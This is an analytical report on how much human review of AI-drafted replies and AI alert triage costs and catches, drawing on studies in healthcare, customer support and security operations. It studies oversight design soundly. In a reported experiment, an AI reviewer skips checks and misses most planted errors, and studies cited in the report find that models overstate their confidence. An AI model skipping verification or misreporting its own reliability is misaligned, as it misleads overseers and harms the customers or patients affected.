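Expected editing time is an average over all drafts, including those the agent discards and replaces. Suppose an agent needs three minutes to write a reply and 90 seconds to read and check a draft. Drafts then save time only if editing averages less than 90 seconds. An agent who sends 50% of drafts unchanged, spends a minute fixing 30% and rewrites the other 20% will average 54 seconds of editing, so each reply takes 144 seconds instead of 180. If the agent has to rewrite half the drafts, they save no time, even if the other half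 need no editing.

A support agent who writes a reply from scratch also has to look up the order and the policy. If checking a draft properly requires the same lookups, the draft mainly saves typing. The agent can always make review faster than writing by skipping the check, and a manager who measures only time will see that as an improvement.

### Measured savings on patient messages

Doctors' replies to patients are the best-studied case, and AI drafts have saved little measurable time on them. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) covers 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. The 52 who volunteered were randomly assigned to receive drafts immediately (25) or three weeks later (27). The other 70 received no drafts and served as a comparison. The health-record software logged when each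 physician opened a message, began a reply and sent it.

Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and made the replies 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase, so there may have been no real change. The interval excludes the 20% reduction that the researchers had planned the study around.

These changes are small in absolute terms. Before the drafts arrived, the group with immediate access had a median reading time of 26 seconds and a median reply time of 70 seconds. Applied to those medians, the estimates imply about six more seconds of reading and about four fewer seconds of replying.

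An extra six seconds is not enough time to read most drafts. Two drafts printed in full in the paper have 103 and 160 words, which would take roughly 25 and 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Physicians may have done some of the reading after clicking "Start with Draft", when the log counted the time as reply time, and not every message came with a draft. Even so, they would have had little time to compare each draft with the patient's chart.

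Other pilots also found that drafts reduced the effort clinicians reported but not the time they spent. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford who used 20% of the drafts on average. Their reading, writing and reply times did not change, but they reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, include another live pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes measured time savings as inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

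That relief may be real, since editing a text can be less tiring than starting one. But people judge their own speed badly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that software developers in a study by the research organisation METR were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had sped them up.

Staff also spend time on drafts they don't use. In the New York hospital study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the system drafted a reply to every message, although staff left 80% unanswered. Better prompts raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%. The drafts reduced turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget, but the researchers warned that reviewing drafts might cancel out the gain.

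Glancing at unused drafts could easily take more time than the used drafts save. Suppose the AI drafts replies to 100 messages, and staff answer 20 of them and use a fifth of the drafts for those. They use four drafts and save 80 seconds in total. If they glance at each of the other 96 drafts for one second, they lose 96 seconds, which is more than they saved.

### Estimated edits in the Dartmouth study

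Researchers at Dartmouth College estimated how much clinicians would edit drafts rather than how much time they would spend. The university's account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations and warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing. The paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), used about 144,000 of those conversations as training data. Its three test sets contain 700 messages.

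The researchers had a language model compare each AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and count what the clinician would have to add or delete. On a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result. With a prompt that described eight themes of a good reply, its drafts would have reduced editing by 26%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained reached 25%.

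These figures are better than they look, because a reply by another clinician would have reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians differ so much in what they choose to say that many of the expected edits reflect preference rather than error. A clinician might be happy to send a draft that differs from what they would have written, so the method probably overstates how much they would edit in practice. It also treats deleting a sentence the same as adding one, though adding usually takes longer.

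Some differences matter more than style. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompts or training did so in 2%. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to change her diet, while the physician asked if she could be pregnant. That question takes seconds to type, but the physician has to think of it without help from the draft.

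Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth he guessed that drafts help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. At 75%, he thought, writing from scratch might be quicker. If he is right, even the best drafts in the study would save little time, since about three-quarters of the editing would remain. The team has left measuring editing time to future work.

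Customer support may benefit more, at least for less experienced staff. Lijo summarises Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of support agents, in which less-skilled agents resolved 30% more cases per hour with the AI assistant and the quality of their work rose. The most skilled agents gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. This fits the time-saving condition, because an expert who writes good replies quickly gains less from a draft but still has to read it.

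### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo, an independent researcher, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. The early minutes find the most, and each further minute finds less. The invented support team fits this curve if κ is 56 seconds:

| Review time per draft | Work per day | Catch rate | Wrong replies sent per day |
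|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0% | 60 |
| 20 seconds | 6.7 hours | 30% | 42 |
| 90 seconds | 30 hours | 80% | 12 |
| 180 seconds | 60 hours | 96% | 2 |

Doubling review time from 90 to 180 seconds takes another 30 hours and stops only about ten more wrong replies. It also leaves an agent who can write a reply in three minutes with no reason to use a draft.

Review time limits the gain from even a perfect model. If writing a reply takes three minutes and reviewing a draft takes 90 seconds, AI drafting can at most double the speed. Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an output, so the work can be at most 3.7 times as fast if an expert reviews every output. The "roughly 100x faster" figure in OpenAI's announcement counted only the model's time.

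The model also gives an error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. This threshold is κ / (c − R), where κ is the time it takes to find an error, R is the time it takes to repair one that the reviewer catches, and c is the time it takes to deal with one that escapes. If these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / threshold). A reviewer who follows this rule lets errors through at the threshold rate, 0.85% in the example, however often the AI is wrong. If the AI improves, the reviewer checks for less time and misses a larger share of the errors, so the work gets faster but no more accurate until errors are so rare that the reviewer can stop checking. The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as at most one fault per draft, and does not hold under other search curves.

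A reviewer who overrates the AI will check too little. In the same example, suppose the reviewer believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does. If the AI's true error rate is above 8.5%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the time lost to the extra errors the reviewer misses is included.

### An experiment with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of this model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs that gave nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time in the companies' official filings, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each escaped error as ten hours lost.

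In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty briefs at each level:

| Lookups per brief | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

A single random lookup would have exposed the fault about 15% of the time, so the reviewer was fairly good at choosing where to look. Nine lookups covered every figure, but when the fault in a support draft is an omission, there is no such complete list of things to check.

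In another part, the reviewer chose how much to check. Of the 40 briefs, 12 (30%) were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every brief and caught every wrong figure. When he told it the error rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief on average and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. It missed nine of the 12 wrong figures, so the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%.

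Skipping the check was sensible given what the reviewer had been told. At the stated error rate of 3%, skipping it loses an expected 18 minutes, while looking up all nine figures takes 27. Instructing the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified helped little. Seven of the 12 wrong figures still got through, and in 26 of the 40 reviews the model labeled the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing.

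One of the model's predictions, that checking would rise gradually with the error rate, did not hold. The reviewer nearly always looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them.

Lijo collected no new data on people. It remains untested whether a support agent's catch rate follows the same curve, or whether agents check less after a manager tells them the system is 97% accurate. Agents might ignore that number and rely on their own experience. An agent with automation bias may also open the right record and still accept the draft, whereas this reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

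Some evidence from people is at least consistent with the theory. Lijo re-examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting finished in 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without GPT-4, but only 60% of them reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The published data cannot distinguish these explanations.

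### Alert volumes and analysts' time

Security teams have even less time per item. According to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), giving 4,500 alerts a day ten minutes each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also attributes to its 2025 survey the findings that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Fuchs (2026), who wrote the paper, is more cautious in its abstract, where he attributes only the first finding to the survey and writes that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated "in many organizations".

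Other surveys report quite different shares of uninvestigated alerts. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which seven staff investigate 37%, leaving 63% uninvestigated. If all seven spent an eight-hour day only on alerts, they would have about two minutes for each one they investigated, which suggests that many of those investigations are brief. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), a survey of 250 professionals, reports that 28% of alerts go uninvestigated. Of those surveyed, 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. Vendors sponsored the SANS paper and both of these surveys, and they benefit if the backlog looks large.

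More staff would not solve every problem. In a newer SANS Institute survey (2026), 24% of security leaders named poor visibility across the organisation as their biggest barrier, ranking it above staff shortages.

Better tools can shorten each investigation. Banstola and colleagues, who built the SOC AI Companion for a university SOC, timed themselves on eight tickets. They handled each ticket twice, once manually and once with the system, and alternated which came first. They report an average saving of about 40%, but the order made a large difference:

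| Tickets | Manual time | Time with the system | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four handled manually first | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| Four handled with the system first | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |
| All eight | 105 min 8 s | 67 min 41 s | 36% |

An analyst who handles a ticket for the second time already knows the case, which inflates the saving in the first row and shrinks it in the second. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. The four manual attempts took 63 minutes 34 seconds in total and the four with the system took 39 minutes 56 seconds, a saving of 37%. But the two groups had different tickets, and only four each. One ticket took nearly 15 minutes with the system because the analyst had to decode the network traffic by hand. Analysts who did not build the tool might also save less.

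Even with the system, a new ticket took about ten minutes. At that pace, 3,000 alerts a day would take 500 hours. According to *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a typical SOC has ten full-time staff. If each works 40 hours a week, the team averages about 57 hours a day over a seven-day week, and alerts are only part of the job.

### Rechecking every closed alert

A SOC can save far more time by letting a model close alerts, but it then has to decide how to find the model's mistakes. Suppose a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day, and three of them come from real attacks. The model misses 7% of attacks, somewhat more than the best systems missed in the benchmark tests, and closes 90% of harmless alerts. The daily averages are:

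| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2.79 | 299.7 | about 302 |
| Closed | 0.21 | 2,697.3 | about 2,698 |

The model misses one attack roughly every five days. Rechecking every alert it closes, at five minutes each, would take analysts about 225 hours a day, or 28 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all 3,000 alerts at the same pace without the model would take 250 hours, so a full recheck takes nine-tenths as long as working without it. Analysts would encounter one missed attack per roughly 12,800 closed alerts, or about 1,070 hours of work.

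A serious breach could cost more than 1,070 hours of work, so a full recheck might be worthwhile in principle, but the typical SOC doesn't have the staff for it. Investigating the escalated alerts for ten minutes each would take about 50 of its 57 staff hours a day. In the remaining seven, analysts could recheck about 80 of the closed alerts, or 3%. A missed attack would most likely be among the other 97%, unless the team could choose which alerts to reopen better than chance.

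The model may still be better than no model. If a team without one investigated a random 37% of its alerts, it would never look at 63% of the attacks, or almost two a day. The model would miss about one-ninth as many, even if nobody rechecked its work. The gap is narrower in practice because real teams open the most severe alerts first, which works better than choosing at random. The comparison also assumes that the model's miss rate in the live network is 7%.

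### Why people miss rare attacks

An analyst who spends five minutes on each closed alert can review 96 in an eight-hour shift. At one missed attack per 12,800 alerts, the analyst would come across one about every 133 shifts. In the other shifts, the model would be correct on every alert the analyst reviewed.

People search badly under these conditions. They are more likely to overlook a target that seldom appears, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Lijo cites a 2005 *Nature* paper on this effect by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, "Rare items often missed in visual searches".

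One likely reason is that searchers learn from experience when to stop. An analyst who has found nothing in thousands of alerts tends to spend less time looking, and this almost always does no harm. The analyst may also come to expect harmless alerts, and so need stronger evidence to believe that an odd login is a threat. Both effects can occur without fatigue, although hours of the same result are also tiring. Feedback rarely corrects the habit of stopping early, because an attack missed by both the analyst and the recheck usually stays hidden.

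Visual search differs from reading logs, so the size of the effect in a SOC is uncertain. Lijo's experiment cannot provide an estimate because it included no faulty briefs at an error rate of 2% and only one at 5%. The physician study by Biro and colleagues cannot provide one either, because faults were far more common in it.

A full recheck would therefore catch fewer missed attacks than expected for the hours spent. If analysts recognised half of the missed attacks they opened, the SOC would spend about 2,140 hours for each one it found.

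## Deciding which outputs a person reviews, and when

Few teams have the staff to check every output properly, so most need a rule for choosing which ones a person reviews. Laws and model developers' terms already determine whether a person must review some outputs, such as refused insurance claims, so a team can choose only among the rest.

### Five rules

| Rule | What it saves | Errors it lets through | What it assumes |
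|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | No review time, though drafts may still save typing | Those the reviewer misses | Reviewers have enough time and stay attentive |
| Review by topic or consequence | Time on low-stakes items | Errors on unlisted topics and in items filed under the wrong topic | The topic predicts the harm, and the sorting is accurate |
| Review when the model is uncertain | Time on items the model is sure about | Confident errors | The model's confidence tracks its accuracy |
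| Let the system act under supervision | Waiting time and most review time | Errors nobody notices in time | Failures are visible while someone can still step in |
| Audit a sample afterwards | Nearly all review time | Every error, until an audit exposes its cause | The company can tolerate or repair the harm |

A rule that selects replies for review by topic is predictable because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence score. A bank could require a person to approve every reply about a disputed payment. But software usually sorts the messages by topic, and if it files "That transfer was not mine" under general questions, the reply goes out unchecked.

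Supervision suits chats better than alerts, since an unhappy customer often complains during the conversation and a wrongly closed alert prompts no complaint.

Any team that lets some outputs through unchecked also needs to audit a sample of them large enough to contain some errors. A shop might require an agent's approval for all refunds above $100, have agents review other drafts when the model's confidence is low, and audit 2% of the rest.

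### When a review is worth its cost

A simple cost rule helps to decide which items belong in the review queue. Review an item if

> error probability × catch rate × harm > cost of review

Suppose 5% of drafted replies are faulty, agents catch 60% of the faults, and a faulty reply causes $40 of harm. A review costs $0.75, which is 90 seconds of an agent's time at $30 an hour. Each review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × $40 = $1.20 of harm, so it is worth doing. If only 1% of drafts are faulty, a review prevents an average of $0.24 of harm, about a third of its cost. The break-even fault rate is about 3.1%. A manager who assumed that agents catch every fault would calculate 1.9% and pay for some reviews that cost more than they save.

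The same rule applies to closed alerts. The SOC in the earlier workload example had one missed attack per 12,845 closed alerts, or roughly 12,800. If a recheck costs $5 and analysts recognise 70% of the missed attacks they open, the harm from a missed attack has to exceed

> $5 × 12,845 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $92,000

for the recheck to pay. If analysts recognise only half, because people tend to overlook rare targets, the figure rises to about $128,000.

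A serious breach can cost far more than that. Ndichu and colleagues cite an average of $4.88 million from a 2024 IBM report. But many missed attacks never lead to a breach, or another alert exposes them first. At IBM's average, the recheck pays for itself if at least one in 53 missed attacks would lead to a breach that the recheck could have prevented, but few SOCs know what that fraction is for them.

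A SOC without the staff for a full recheck can still use the rule to choose which alerts to reopen first. If alerts that the system closed after finding no records are ten times as likely to be wrong as the average closed alert, rechecking one is worth the cost once a wrong closure would cause about $9,200 in harm. An alert on a server that holds customer data may also be worth rechecking when one on a test machine is not.

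The rule omits harms that are hard to measure in money. A reply that reveals a patient's diagnosis to a relative has no obvious price, and whether the company entered $40 or $4,000, the figure would be a judgement that the calculation obscures. The company can instead require a person to review every draft on such topics. The rule may also undercount harm to people outside the company, since the company loses nothing when it wrongly refuses a customer's request and the customer believes the refusal is correct.

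The rule also treats errors as separate events. Suppose a support team sends 1,200 replies a day and 1% are faulty, all because one help article gives an old return deadline. The errors cause $480 of harm a day, yet under the rule no single draft is worth reviewing. An agent who checked 60 random drafts a day, for $45, would expect to catch the error about once every three days. Correcting the article would then prevent all the later errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of when to pass a model's answers to experts, weighs the information each review provides for future decisions against the delay each extra case adds to the experts' queue.

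### Confident errors and uncertainty thresholds

An uncertainty threshold is the confidence level below which a person reviews the output. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs. If the model is right with probability p, acting on its answer costs an average of (1 − p) × the cost of an error, while asking a person costs one review. The model should therefore escalate when

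> p < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

For the $40 reply, the threshold is 98.1% if the reviewer always corrects the error. With a catch rate of 60%, it falls to 96.9%, which matches the break-even error rate of 3.1%. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that companies plan to deploy, likewise counts the outcome after human review as part of the system's performance, instead of treating an escalated case as solved.

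A confidence threshold misses errors the model is confident about, because nobody reviews drafts that score above it. Suppose a shop has shortened its return period from 30 days to 14, but the help article still says 30. The model drafts a wrong answer from the article and reports 99% confidence, which reflects how well the answer fits the material it has, not whether that material is correct. Raising the threshold to 99.5% might catch this draft, but people would then have to review nearly all the correct drafts too.

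This also happened in Canale's simulation, where the model could close an alert as harmless if its stated confidence was at least 0.7. A stricter version required 0.9 and sent alerts with a high risk score to analysts whatever the model's confidence. It caught only a third of the attacks that the model had dismissed under the looser rule. The model had dismissed the other two-thirds with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

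DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, mainly about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

Averages can hide large errors in a model's estimates of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 in one comment condition. A support team's model could have a similarly good average but be far too confident about, say, customs charges, so the team should check the threshold separately for each main topic.

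Instructions helped some models apply a threshold. When the prompt said that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained to do the cost calculation and made almost every choice correctly when the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it used a made-up accuracy figure, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. A company can therefore train a model to do the calculation, but the company has to get the error rate from its own records.

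#### Calibrating a threshold on past cases

Calibration means comparing a model's confidence with how often it was right. It is especially important when the model states its confidence in words, because those statements tend to be too high, according to *LoMASA* (2026). *LoMASA* describes a sales assistant that instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to its options, and sets thresholds on the calibrated probabilities to meet a target error rate.

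A support team could calibrate its threshold as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of past drafts, including those the model was sure about.
2. Have experienced agents check each draft carefully against the records.
3. Group the drafts by confidence and count the faulty ones in each group.
4. Review future drafts in the groups whose error rate is above the break-even point.

In an invented sample of 2,000 drafts, the results might be:

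| Model's confidence | Drafts | Faulty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 800 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 95% to just under 99% | 600 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 90% to just under 95% | 400 | 28 | 7% |
| Below 90% | 200 | 45 | 22.5% |

With a break-even rate of 3.1%, agents should review drafts below 95% confidence. Compared with a review of all 2,000 drafts, and with the same catch rate of 60%, the results would be:

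| | Review everything | Review below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 2,000 | 600 |
| Cost of review | $1,500 | $450 |
| Faulty drafts stopped | 60 | about 44 |
| Faulty replies sent | 40 | about 56 |
| Harm prevented, minus cost of review | $900 | about $1,300 |

The threshold is the better trade-off, but about 16 more customers receive a wrong answer. The catch rate might also improve, because 12% of the drafts agents see would be faulty instead of 5%, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones.

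A calibrated threshold can become outdated when the company changes its model, policies or products. The team might not notice, because a reply sent without review leaves no record of whether it was correct. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* therefore estimates how confidence relates to accuracy using only cases that experts have reviewed. A team that reviews only low-confidence drafts would learn nothing about errors in high-confidence drafts, so it should also keep checking a random sample of those.

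This method works badly for alerts because attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues report that in one large SOC, only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. A random sample of 10,000 alerts would contain about one alert from a true attack, far too few to compare error rates at different confidence levels. The team would have to add past incidents or simulated attacks to the sample, and the next real attack may look different from those.

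### The Alibaba experiment

The best evidence on supervision in customer service comes from a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. It tested supervision of a 2024 system that talked to customers directly, not approval of drafts.

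For the first two weeks of August, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 workers supervised the AI on standardised issues while still handling all other chats themselves, and the other 345 continued without it. The AI could take on only a small share of the work, since 5.8% of all chats in the study involved standardised issues.

Supervisors could watch the AI's chats and take over at any time. A monitoring algorithm also transferred chats to them when it detected that the AI couldn't solve the problem or that the customer was frustrated or sceptical. Wang and colleagues measured how long each chat lasted, how customers rated it from 1 to 5, and whether the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Customers rated only 17% of chats.

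#### Overall effects

Overall, workers with the AI had chats about 3% shorter, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. On the standardised issues, their chats were about 15% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. On the other issues, which people still handled alone, chats were about 2% shorter and ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats less often, so they may have given customers more attention.

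The estimated increase in repeat contacts on standardised issues was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to +5.2. The increase was statistically significant in the hourly analysis but not in the daily one, so the AI may have left somewhat more problems unsolved.

#### Results by type of takeover

Workers took over about two-thirds of the 11,069 chats that the AI began. The researchers matched each of these 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker without the AI had handled from the start:

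| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a technical problem | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged an upset customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

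The paper reports a 64.6% reduction for chats that the AI finished alone, but this is a change on a logarithmic scale written as a percentage. The table shows all four durations converted from that scale.

Takeover worked for technical problems because the worker could do what the AI could not. These transfers also tended to happen early, before the customer was very annoyed. The customer lost some time but was about as satisfied as one who had dealt with a person throughout.

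Transfers for upset customers came later than technical transfers, after more failed exchanges, and the workers seemed to make less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, versus 10.0 after a technical transfer, and scored lower for seeking information, offering solutions and taking initiative. Their empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is learned helplessness, where workers try less because they think they can't change the outcome.

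Pay may have contributed to the difference. Workers received a quality bonus for chats they handled alone, but the paper describes pay for standardised chats only in terms of volume. If that pay depended only on volume, workers had little financial reason to win back an angry customer. Pay can't explain the whole difference, because the same pay applied after technical transfers.

Customers are in the second row because they became upset, and some of them would have been upset with a person too. If the matched chats contained fewer such customers, the table makes takeover look worse than it was. Takeover times were also not randomly assigned, so the benefit of stepping in earlier is plausible but unproven.

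Low customer ratings may not point to errors. Ratings of the AI's unassisted chats fell by 0.86 points, although repeat contacts did not clearly change. The researchers think customers disliked how the AI communicated, not how well it solved the problem. A supervisor who looked only for unsolved problems would have missed this dissatisfaction.

#### Staffing the takeover

A company can train specialists to supervise the AI or have support staff supervise it while handling their own chats. Specialists may step in sooner, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers and could lose touch with ordinary cases. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* reports that co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for these specialists. It also reports that the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer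 service staff with AI in 2024 and later brought people back after the AI struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations.

Reviewing drafts would avoid part of Taobao's problem, since the agent sees a bad answer before the customer does. A company that uses a chatbot could get some of the same benefit by sending customers whose first message is angry straight to a person. The experiment did not test either approach.

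### Automatic closing and containment in a SOC

Security teams disagree about automatically closing alerts and automatically containing suspected attacks, for example by locking an account or isolating a computer. Closing an alert ends the investigation, so doing it wrongly leaves an attacker in the system, while wrong containment stops legitimate work.

The main argument for closing alerts automatically is their volume. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, an analyst who must approve every closure will almost always agree with the system. The security chiefs whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed called automation essential. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed an LLM to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

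For containment, speed matters more. One analyst in the same study argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong verdict, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automatic actions were too risky. A SOC manager warned that the system might block a partner's domain or isolate a critical server. Most of the practitioners preferred a system that assists analysts to one that acts alone.

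Whether an action should wait for a person's approval depends partly on how much harm it would do if the alert were false. Suppose an alert has a 90% chance of being real, and waiting half an hour for approval would give a real attacker time to do $1,000 of damage. Waiting then costs $900 on average. If mistakenly locking an employee's account costs $200 in lost work, locking it at once costs $20 on average. If mistakenly isolating the server that takes all the company's orders costs $50,000, isolating it at once costs $5,000 on average. The security operations center (SOC) should lock the account automatically but ask a person before isolating the server, even though the alert is equally likely to be real in both cases.

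Most of the practitioners wanted LLMs to lean towards false alarms. This makes sense for closing alerts, because a cautious system leaves more of them open for an analyst. With automatic containment, the same tendency would lock more innocent users out of their accounts. A SOC that automates both needs to set a separate threshold for each.

#### What practitioners report

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, 2026) examines how security staff discuss these choices. It analyses 892 posts from three cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posts most often describe LLMs as an aid to an analyst's own work. Fewer describe triage in which a person approves the model's decision, and only five describe letting a system handle whole classes of routine work alone.

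Of the 47 posts with an opinion on autonomy, 41 were negative, often because the writer had seen unreliable results. Some teams had still found a limited role for it. One team based its review rule on potential harm. A model handled noisy alerts with little potential for harm and sent only the unusual ones to people. One security chief described a system that isolated computers and disabled suspicious accounts without waiting for approval.

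Reported workloads also varied. One analyst reported that triage time had fallen from around 45 minutes to less than two, while another person said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the LLM as dealing with incidents. These accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to post, so they cannot show how common either result is. They also predate the newest models.

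#### Evidence from deployed systems

Adoption has moved faster than the evidence. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that few tested a system in a working SOC. There is comparatively little evidence that the other systems would remain effective with real data and staff.

Wei and colleagues mention AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past actions and automatically closes alerts it classifies as harmless. Its developers reported that it meaningfully reduced workload with few false negatives. But a system that imitates analysts can also learn their mistakes. If analysts used to dismiss a certain kind of attack, the system will dismiss it too, and a test against their old decisions will count the closure as correct.

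Canale tested a way to limit which alerts the model can close. Fixed rules send severe or high-risk alerts directly to analysts, and the model decides only the rest. In three simulated networks, the rules sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. With only 25 cases, the model's true miss rate could still be above 10%. In three new simulated networks, the model dismissed four attacks.

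The fixed rules protect only against attacks that the earlier stages classify as serious. The full system found 61% of attacks in the first three networks, with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of types that the researchers had not used to tune it.

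## Designing the review and testing that it works

Once a team decides which outputs people review, it has to decide who reviews them, what reviewers see and what their pay depends on. Experiments support some of the usual recommendations better than others, so a team also needs to test its own process.

### Who reviews, and with what authority

Reviewers need to know the rules the output must follow. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers corrected 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, which they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules, although those rules appeared on every screen.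 A new support agent might likewise notice a wrong order number but miss a refund that the policy excludes.

Recent practice may matter more than seniority. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts with a year or less of experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their day on this kind of email.

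Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, but also rejected more correct figures. This is a reason to have a mix of reviewers, and perhaps not to give the job only to the system's keenest supporters.

A reviewer also needs the power to act. Article 14 of the AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, and it is just as useful elsewhere. An agent should be able to reject a draft without a manager's consent and to have a faulty help article corrected. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends that companies train reviewers, assess what they have learned, and record both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. Both records are needed to tell what the reviewer changed.

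### Evidence beside each claim

Sources beside a claim can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated its answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. They moved the mouse over a link to see its address, which the study counted as checking it, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). Support agents probably have more reason to check than these participants, who earned $2 each and could ask whatever they liked, but the study shows that a numbered link is not enough to make people check.

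Evidence may work better when it is part of the display. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources that opened from a dropdown button. The equivalent for a support draft is to show the exact policy sentence and relevant order line next to each claim.

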